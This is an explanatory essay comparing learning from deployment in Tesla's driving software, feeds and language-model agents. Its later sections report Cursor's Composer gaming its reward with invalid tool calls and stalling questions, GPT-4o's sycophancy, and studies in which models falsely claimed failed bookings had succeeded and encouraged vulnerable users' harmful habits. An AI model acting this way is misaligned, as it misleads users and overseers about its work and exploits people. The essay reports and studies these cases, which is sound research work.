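By Tesla's estimates, the record is already good evidence on injuries and airbag deployments. It is very little evidence on pedestrian collisions, because typical human drivers would also have had a clean record about 59% of the time. The count of zero injuries also depends on Tesla's definition, which includes only collisions where the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. That exclusion seems reasonable if the human estimate leaves out the same sort of crash. For a fair comparison, the human estimate would also have to cover the same slow city streets.

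The formula also makes one claim in Tesla's European submission less impressive, namely that test drivers covered 793,000 miles without a collision attributable to FSD. Manually driven Teslas in North America have about 0.3 major collisions over that distance on average, so an ordinary driver would probably have had none either.

Waymo has by far the strongest driverless record. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, with 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to Fortune. Those percentages depend on the human benchmark, as Tesla's do, but the drop in injury crashes is far too large to be explained by chance. At the human rate Tesla uses, drivers would cause about 370 injury crashes over 127 million miles, and an 80% reduction would leave about 75. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to support a similar conclusion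 about deaths. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million miles, but RAND's calculation requires 275 million even with no deaths.

Waymo reached this point with about one eightieth of the miles that Tesla's customers have driven. Kothari recalls in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's first 10 million miles took ten years and the next 10 million took one. Waymo's lead is strong evidence that a fleet's total mileage doesn't determine who can remove the driver. It doesn't show that mileage is useless, because Tesla was trying to build a system for nearly any road on cheaper hardware, while Waymo kept to mapped areas.

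Tesla's driverless total is growing quickly. On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles, but Kothari noted that the company hadn't said whether these included miles driven with monitors or during testing before the paid service began.

Tesla has enough supervised miles for RAND's purpose, but they measure the safety of a car with a person ready to brake, not of the software driving alone. The miles are also spread across many software versions. Tesla has been releasing updates about once a month, so an average release would cover about 800 million miles and have about 130 major collisions before the next one replaced it. By the usual rule for A/B tests, that is enough to detect a release with about 30% fewer collisions than the last, but not one with 5% fewer or a similarly small increase.

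### Musk's two totals

In 2016 Elon Musk wrote that worldwide regulatory approval for self-driving would need something like 6 billion miles. In January 2026 he put the data needed for safe unsupervised driving at about 10 billion miles.

FSD passed the first total before February 2026, when Tesla reported more than 8 billion miles, but worldwide approval did not follow. In October 2026 Tesla listed 17 markets for FSD, including ten European countries, and in all 17 it was approved only with a driver supervising.

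The fleet reached the second total, 10 billion miles, in May 2026. According to Agent009, in *Tesla Logs 10 Billion Miles Using Full Service Driving*, it was then adding about 29 million miles a day, twice the rate at the start of the year. Tesla's decisions about supervision had little connection with the threshold. The company had removed the monitors from its first robotaxis in January, well before the fleet reached 10 billion miles, in a few areas that it chose. Customers' cars did not gain permission to drive unsupervised when the fleet reached that total.

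Neither number came with a published calculation, and it is hard to see how one could be done. A mileage total doesn't show how many of the miles were new to the software or how many were uploaded, and the offline studies found that a thousand well-chosen clips can be as useful as millions. The 10 billion is close to RAND's 8.8 billion, but RAND's figure is for testing a finished system, and Musk's was for the data needed to build one. By late October the counter had reached 16.7 billion miles, 6.6 billion of them in cities, and owners still had to watch the road.

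## Stop signs: the 2022 Tesla recall and learned human habits

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software could roll through stop signs. Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), describes this behavior as a feature that Tesla had designed. The cars did not pick it up from their owners, though most drivers also roll through stop signs. Version 12, a year and a half later, provides better evidence of a learned habit.

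### A feature with seven conditions

Tesla introduced the "rolling stop" on 20 October 2020, in an update for the limited group of customers then testing FSD Beta. It let a car pass through an intersection at up to 5.6 mph without stopping first, under seven conditions:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
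3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists.
6. The car had a good enough view as it approached.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla's rolling-stop feature had an on-off setting and a sharp cut-off speed, which a habit learned from drivers would not have. The cut-off of 5.6 mph is 2.5 metres per second, a round number that a programmer might choose. Programmers still wrote Tesla's control software by hand at the time, so they chose to copy a human custom, with safeguards, although traffic law requires a full stop.

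Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function and decided on 20 January to disable it. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* calls the recall proactive, though Consumer Reports' *Tesla Recalls 'Full Self-Driving' Because Vehicles Can Roll Through Stop Signs* points out that it came the day after the second meeting. Starting in early February, a software update removed the feature, so owners did not have to visit a service centre. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims related to the feature. That is only weak evidence of safety, because the filing doesn't say how many owners had switched the feature on or how often their cars rolled through stop signs.

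### The 2023 recall

A year later, another recall involving stop signs covered all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. NHTSA had tested the software, told Tesla of its concerns on 25 January 2023 and asked for a recall. Tesla agreed on 7 February without accepting the agency's analysis. NHTSA (2023) and Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describe the same four problems differently.

| Situation | NHTSA's account | Tesla's account | Origin |
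|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Enters without a complete stop | How long the car seems to stand still, especially at a clear intersection | Unknown |
| Yellow lights | Enters on a steady yellow without due caution | Drives or turns through on a "stale" yellow | Unknown |
| Turn-only lanes | Drives straight on from the lane | Changes out of the lane to go straight | Unknown |
| Speed limits | Responds too little to changes in the limit, or to a driver's setting above it | Adjusts speed by the signs it detects and the driver's setting | Partly designed, since drivers could set a speed above the limit |

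NHTSA wrote that the cars did not stop completely at stop signs, whereas Tesla's wording implies that they stopped, but only briefly.

In 2022 Tesla listed the seven conditions in the recall form's field for the cause of the defect, but in 2023 it entered "NR", for not reported. The cause could have been hand-written code, a learned part of the planning software, or a perception error, such as mistaking a turn-only lane for an ordinary one. The 2023 remedy was also vague. Tesla promised an update that would "improve" how the car handled the four situations, whereas in 2022 it had disabled a named function.

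Tesla found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. Musk said that calling a software update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong!" (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*). Raj Rajkumar, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that an update could fix everything, because cameras miss a lot. His objection would apply to perception problems, but a car that sees a stop sign and rolls past it needs a different fix.

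### What version 12 copied

In August 2023 Musk streamed a 45-minute drive around Palo Alto in an unreleased build of the end-to-end version 12. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Musk said no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign, because the network imitated human drivers. At one intersection the car slowed, rolled over the painted marking and drove on. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said Tesla had analysed data and found that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

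If drivers almost never come to a full stop and Tesla had to train the network separately to do so, imitation alone was presumably producing rolling stops. The evidence is thin, consisting of two remarks at a promotional event and one rolling stop on video. But Musk had no obvious reason to invent the problem, and the car's behaviour was consistent with it.

### How many drivers stop

Independent studies mostly find far more full stops than Tesla did. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a page on an Arizona cycling-law site, collects roadside observations by Feest, McKelvie, Trinkaus, and Lebbon and colleagues, along with counts from Gwinnett County, Georgia, and Portland, Oregon.

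| Observation | Setting | Drivers who stopped fully |
|---|---|---|
| Feest, 1968 | California, no cross traffic | 15% |
| McKelvie, 1986 | No conflicting traffic, stationary for 2 seconds | 24.1% |
| Trinkaus, 1997 | Four residential T-junctions, over 17 years | About 37%, falling to 1% |
| Gwinnett County, 1997 | All-way stops | 7.4% |
| Portland, 2006–07 | Motorists in a city study | 22% |
| Lebbon and colleagues, 2007 | No conflicting traffic | 4.6% |

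Some of these figures rest on weak evidence. Gwinnett County's percentages for its four categories of behaviour exactly match 2, 3, 6 and 16 cars out of 27, so the sample may have been only 27 cars. Trinkaus watched drivers at signs that the town had apparently put up to slow traffic, and drivers tend to ignore signs they think are unnecessary. Only his final figure is close to Tesla's.

The wording of Tesla's figure may explain much of the gap. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first says about 5%, and his companion corrects him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. That would be the share of people who always stop, while roadside observers measure the share of cars that stop at one sign. If every driver stopped fully 15% of the time, independently at each sign, only 0.34% would do so at three signs in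 a row. Real drivers have habits, so the share would fall more slowly, but the two kinds of figure could still be compatible.

How stops are measured also matters. A car can record whether its speed reached exactly zero, which an observer at the kerb can't easily judge. One traffic-engineering worksheet has a separate category for cars that "practically" stop, at up to 3 mph. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, counts drivers who stop on the crosswalk as only partly compliant.

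The studies agree that most drivers don't stop when the road is clear. *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest's original study, used stop signs because the rule is simple and easy to observe. It found that 58% of drivers made a rolling stop, at 2 to 10 mph, when there was no cross traffic. McKelvie found that most drivers stopped if another vehicle was nearby. Mounce (1981) made 2,830 observations at 66 intersections and found fewer violations where the main road was busy and more where drivers had an open view. Tesla's engineers had programmed the car to make a rolling stop under similar conditions, so version 12 may have learned much the same custom from video.

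Rolling through stop signs may also do less harm than it seems to. Stokes and colleagues (2000) attributed most crashes at rural two-way stops to drivers who misjudged oncoming traffic, and fewer to drivers who disregarded the sign. But a person who rolls through has usually checked for cyclists, and the safety of software that copies the roll depends on how well it checks.

### Adding a rule that most drivers break

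Suppose 85 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at 5 mph when the intersection is empty, and the other 15 stop. A network trained to minimise the squared error in speed would learn the average, 4.25 mph, a speed none of the drivers chose. A network that picks the most common behaviour would roll through every time, and one that picks at random in proportion to the recordings would roll through 85% of the time. More recordings would only make the network copy the drivers' habits more precisely.

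Another failure on the same drive had a different cause. Vice's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo* describes how the car started toward a red light after the left-turn arrow went green, and Musk had to take over. He said the solution was "to feed the network a bunch more video of traffic lights". That is a reasonable fix for red lights, because nearly all drivers wait at them and more video adds correct examples, but more video of stop signs would mostly add rolling stops.

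Engineers can correct a copied habit in at least three ways, all of which have costs.

Tesla could train the network only on full stops. If 0.5% of clips showed one, finding 10,000 would take 2 million clips, compared with about 67,000 if the share were 15%. A large fleet could collect either number. Bias is a harder problem, because people mostly make full stops when there is other traffic. The network could learn to stop for the traffic and ignore the sign, like the network that learned to brake when the dashboard light came on. Engineers therefore need examples of full stops at empty intersections, which are the rarest kind. Drivers who always stop may also be unusually hesitant elsewhere, and the network would copy that hesitancy.

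Engineers could reweight the clips, keeping them all but making full stops count for more. If full stops are 15% of the clips, each must count about 51 times as much as a roll to make up 90% of the total weight. If they are 0.5%, each must count about 1,800 times as much. A few clips then carry most of the weight, so the network may learn the peculiarities of one junction or driver. With 90% of the weight on full stops, a network that chose in proportion to the weights would still roll through one stop sign in ten.

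Engineers could add an explicit rule in code that stops the car before the line, whatever the network outputs. They can test such a rule and remove it easily, as Tesla removed the rolling stop. But the rule works only if the software detects the sign, finds the line and recognises which lanes the sign applies to. It also brings back some of the hand-written code that version 12 was meant to replace. Few recordings show a car standing still at an empty intersection, so the network might hesitate to set off after a forced stop. Reinforcement learning allows a softer version that balances a penalty for rolling against the one for needless delay.

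Musk's remark that there was no code for stop signs suggests that Tesla selected or reweighted clips. Either way, training a network to change one behaviour can disturb others. According to Electrek, the person riding with Musk said that "this version had a slight regression with traffic lights". Nobody attributed this to the stop-sign training, but Li Auto's experiments also showed uneven rule-following as the data grew.

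### Later cases

Some habits come from how people label the training video. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* summarises a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla employees who labelled video. Some said Tesla had told them to ignore signs banning right turns on red or U-turns. Quartz, citing the same report, quotes one who called it "a driver-first mentality". If the workers are right, this behaviour was both designed and learned, because people decided which rules to leave out and the network learned from the rest.

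Tesla designed FSD's speed settings deliberately. Claims Journal (2026) lists the American driving modes as Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, and says FSD can exceed speed limits in the United States. European drivers get Speed Offset, which allows speeds above the limit, and Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts to the flow of traffic. Like the rolling stop, Contextual Max Speed turns a human custom into a feature. GoAuto (2026) quotes a spokesperson who understood that Sweden would vote for EU approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function, but the agency representing Sweden on the committee said it was still assessing its position. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but approved FSD because the driver remains responsible.

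The cause of other speeding is unclear. The cars may have been following drivers' settings, copying other drivers or misreading signs. The Next Web (2026) cites a Reuters report in which at least five data labellers said they routinely saw clips of Teslas speeding on FSD. Tesla's data engine had found the behaviour, but engineers and managers treated it as a low priority and gave more attention to unusual roads and lighting.

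A Belgian test shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart from outside. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reported that FSD broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones that a road-safety group tested around Brussels. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* puts the share at 55% and the average speed at 44 km/h. But in 90% of the zones the car's screen showed a limit of 50 km/h, sometimes moments after the system had correctly read a 30 km/h sign. A car travelling at 44 km/h would have been within the limit on its screen, so the most likely cause is that the system failed to recognise or retain the correct limit.

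The same cars repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on Belgian "cycle streets", where that is illegal. In one test drive, the software tried to pass the same cyclist four times, and the driver stopped it each time. The network could have learned this from countries where it is legal, but it also failed to recognise the speed limit on every cycle street tested, so it may not have identified the street type.

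The cause of the most serious stop-sign case is also unknown. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that its driver-assistance software was on, but that alone doesn't show whether the software copied a human habit or failed to detect the sign.

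## How language-model agents differ from feeds and cars

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A coding agent asked to fix a bug may read ten files, change two, run the tests and report back. Users accept, correct or reject the result, so the developer can train on their reactions much as feed engineers train on clicks. A chat assistant is the simplest case, since its only action is a reply.

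The table compares agents with feeds and cars. The last column gives the effect on learning from deployment for agents.

| Property | Feeds and advertising | Driving | Language-model agents | Effect for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | A list of candidates, about 1,500 at Twitter | Steering, braking, accelerating | Almost any text, command or edit | Harder |
| Length of a task | One showing | Seconds for a manoeuvre, minutes or hours for a trip | Seconds to many hours | Harder as tasks get longer |
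| How soon success shows | Seconds, or days for a purchase | Seconds | Seconds for a code suggestion, months for a bad design | Harder, except in short tasks |
| How clearly success shows | The click is clear, its value isn't | A crash is clear, the reason for a takeover often isn't | Clear if a test can check the work, vague for advice | Easier for code, harder for advice |
| Tracing the outcome to one action | Usually easy | Often possible within a few seconds | Difficult after many steps | Harder |
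| Skills | One | One, in many situations | Many | Easier to spread a gain, harder to protect old skills |
| Speed of change in the world | Hours | Years | In between | Easier than in feeds |
| Cost of an error | Usually a wasted moment | Possibly a life | From a rejected suggestion to lost data or harm to a person | Easier only in low-stakes work |
| Who notices an error | Often nobody | The driver, within seconds | The user, if able to judge the work | Harder |

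### Why long, open-ended work is harder to learn from

Yahoo's news page offered about 20 articles at a time, so a bandit could show each one often enough to measure its click rate. A language model builds a reply from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 words and word fragments, which allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ different replies of 100 fragments. The same long reply will hardly ever appear twice, so the developer has to generalise from each reply to similar ones. Training on text before release makes up for much of this, because the model starts out with mostly sensible replies. Exploration is also harder, because an agent with access to a company's bank account can't make a random payment to learn whether it was a good choice.

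Long tasks also make feedback less informative. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each of 200 steps, it will finish without one only about 13% of the time. When a user rejects the result, the developer gets one label for all 200 steps, and it doesn't show which step went wrong. A feed's engineers get a label for each item shown, and a driver's takeover at least directs engineers to the few seconds before it.

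Users' written corrections partly solve this. A user who replies that the invoice has the wrong date tells the developer what to fix, which a click doesn't do. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that moves the model's original answer toward the one it would have given if it had already seen the user's next message. Training this way on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved scores on standard benchmarks.

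Programmers accept or reject a code suggestion within seconds, but a poor database design may cause no trouble for a year, and by then the AI developer may have replaced the model that wrote it. Tests can at least check code, but nobody may ever find out whether an agent's business plan or divorce advice was good. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that real interactions rarely produce a numerical reward, and that developers typically can't access the systems in which users run the model.

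A driver sees the car heading for a kerb, but someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know the answer, and may give a confident wrong reply a thumbs-up. This difference is especially worrying because more feedback of this kind makes the model better at producing wrong answers that people like. Agents' errors also vary far more in severity than a feed's. A company can let an agent learn freely from rejected code suggestions, but it can't let one learn by deleting databases.

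### Where agents have an advantage

A coding agent that learns to run the tests before reporting success might also learn to check its work when it writes a contract, whereas a feed that gets better at predicting who will watch cooking videos gets no better at anything else. If an agent's improvements do carry over between tasks, each hour of use is worth more to its developer than to a feed's developer.

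A language-model agent's many skills all depend on one set of weights (the model's adjustable parameters), so an update that improves one skill can damage another, as may have happened with Tesla's handling of stop signs and traffic lights. The developer therefore has to retest the whole model before each release.

Agents also need fresh data less urgently than feeds do. On MSN's homepage, a policy frozen for two days got less than half the click rate of a fresh one. Arithmetic and grammar don't go stale, software libraries change over months, and an agent can look up current documentation without retraining. Old training examples therefore stay useful longer, as they probably do in driving.

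### Code completion at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the feature's model on users' choices. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours, which is almost as many as the visits in Yahoo's ten-day log.

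Cursor wanted the model to show fewer bad suggestions. One option was a separate filter that hides suggestions users will probably reject. The engineers instead trained the model itself with a policy gradient method. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its average reward is

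0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns not to make a suggestion when p is lower. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The method needs data from the version of the model it is updating, so each update makes the previous data slightly out of date. Cursor therefore releases new versions to users throughout the day, and the data for the next step is available 1.5 to 2 hours after each release.

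The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, users would have rejected 700 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model and about 490 from the new one in the same time. Jain doesn't give the sample size, the length of the comparison or whether Cursor assigned users at random.

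Tab is closer to a feed than to an agent. Its task takes a moment, the user responds at once, errors do little harm, and the model learns one skill. Its reward improves on clicks in one respect, because it penalizes showing people things they don't want.

### A coding agent and two loopholes

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported the results in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, which works well because a computer is easy to simulate. The team says it trains on real use mainly because the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate.

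Each cycle collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs the new version through a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours. A/B tests on Composer 1.5 showed these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

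Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, margins of error or how many five-hour cycles the changes cover. The first two figures are a little larger than the roughly 1% improvements measured in live tests of well-tuned recommenders.

The team also describes two ways in which Composer gamed its reward. In one, it learned to write invalid tool calls, such as a broken request to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, so an invalid call is the better choice. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

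In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking another one, so the rate of editing would have kept falling. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but Tab's reward was meant to encourage silence. Someone who has asked Composer for an edit needs one, and the zero let Composer avoid risky edits without a penalty.

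Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming more likely but also harder to get away with, because users who are trying to finish their work complain. They write that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This holds for the two cases they describe, each of which either frustrated users or showed up in a simple count. It holds less well for code that looks right but contains a hidden flaw. Users may keep that code for months, which would raise the share of edits that stay.

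At the time, users responded within an hour of most edits. The team expects agents to work longer without supervision, which will make feedback rarer. They also expect feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. A bad result would then be harder to trace to one step.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

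The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Parallel A/B tests carry the same risk when engineers simply add up the results.

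Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

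The A/B test was a weak check on sycophancy. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the test partly measured the signal the company had just added to training. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

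OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault that appeared in one conversation in 1,000 would have affected many people.

Engineers of another production chat system were more cautious about ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) explains that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a system trained on ratings learns to flatter. Users also rarely reward a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer. After a failed experiment, the engineers stopped training directly on these signals and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

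### Models that learn whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the tool's output and rated admissions of failure poorly, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

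In a therapy-like setting, some simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 conversations would be harmful, which would barely change an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

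Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, didn't help much. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

No real people took part, and the simulated users' traits were unusually explicit. In a later paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of different sizes in three settings adapted from the earlier study, with half the users easy to exploit. Larger models exploited those users less in the therapy setting, but more in the settings involving political opinions and advice on risky actions. Most safety benchmarks were poor predictors of which models would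 learn harmful behavior.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on simulated users without giving it information about what each user wanted. They varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the model excused posters who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. It excused everyone more often, including people who had asked for honesty. With no validation-seeking users in training, the rate of excusing posters stayed at its starting level. When the training data stated each user's goal, the model instead targeted the people who wanted validation, as in the earlier study.

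A developer therefore faces one of two problems, depending on how much the model knows about each user. Memory features and user profiles increase what it knows. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that placing a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

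The same study, by researchers at Meta, is also a reason to be cautious about blaming human feedback in general. In three collections of human judgements, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies only slightly more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. Agreement was often appropriate, as when the user's claim was true. But the margin reached 23.4 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where the judges were the most like a product's users because they were members of the public rating answers to their own questions.

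### Experience as the next source of progress

Silver and Sutton make the best-known case for learning from use in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that high-quality human text is running out and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They say agents should instead learn over months or years from the measured consequences of their actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice.

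Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof had ideal conditions on almost every row of the table. The checker responds quickly and rejects errors however persuasive they are, failed attempts harm nobody, and the system can try anything. AlphaProof is good evidence for practice against a reliable checker, which developers of coding agents already use before release. But because it had no users, it is weak evidence for what deployment adds. In Cursor's account, deployment adds the user. OpenAI's update also relied on users, but it was optimised too closely for their approval.

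Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes exam results and carbon dioxide levels, but also likes and visits, which feeds have optimised for years with the usual problems of proxies. They suggest that users could report how satisfied they are, and that the system could use these reports to adjust how it combines other signals, so that people correct a bad reward step by step. They concede that this gives no guarantee. In the GPT-4o case, reported satisfaction was part of what went wrong. However, OpenAI and Cursor corrected their rewards or models fairly quickly once they noticed a problem, whereas Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions.

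Long-term goals would reduce that problem but make feedback scarcer and slower. A language tutor that learned from one exam a term would get about three rewards a year from each student. A million students would provide about 3 million rewards a year, less than 1% of the number of requests Tab handles in a day. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that waiting for real-world results may slow progress, but they see some safety benefit in the delay.

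### The case that gains will be small and narrow

The opposing case draws on the record of the older systems. Improvements to well-tuned recommenders were often around 1%, Tesla's highway crash rate did not measurably improve with four times the mileage, and neither feeds nor fleets learned a second skill. Composer's 2.28% fits that record. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* takes a milder position, predicting that routine weight updates will take hold first in high-volume work with clear feedback. It lists forgetting, poisoned data and the difficulty of undoing a bad update among the obstacles. It also describes a kind of learning that needs fewer resources and is already spreading, in which a system saves useful memories or revises its instructions and a person approves the change.

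The differences in the table weaken this case in two ways. Recommender gains were small partly because large teams had already tuned the systems, and the first learning systems to replace human editors produced much larger gains. Agents still fail at many long tasks, so they may have more room to improve. Small gains could also accumulate. If each five-hour update improved a measure by 0.02%, a year of updates would raise it by about 42%. Bandit theory gives little reason to expect constant gains, though, and a measure such as the share of edits that users keep can't exceed 100%.

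The comparison is also weak because a feed had no second skill to improve, so we can't tell from its record whether an agent's learning would spread from one kind of work to another. The evidence so far is about harmful behaviour rather than skills. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others. Neither of Cursor's accounts reports whether training on programmers' reactions made its models better at anything besides the work those programmers were doing.
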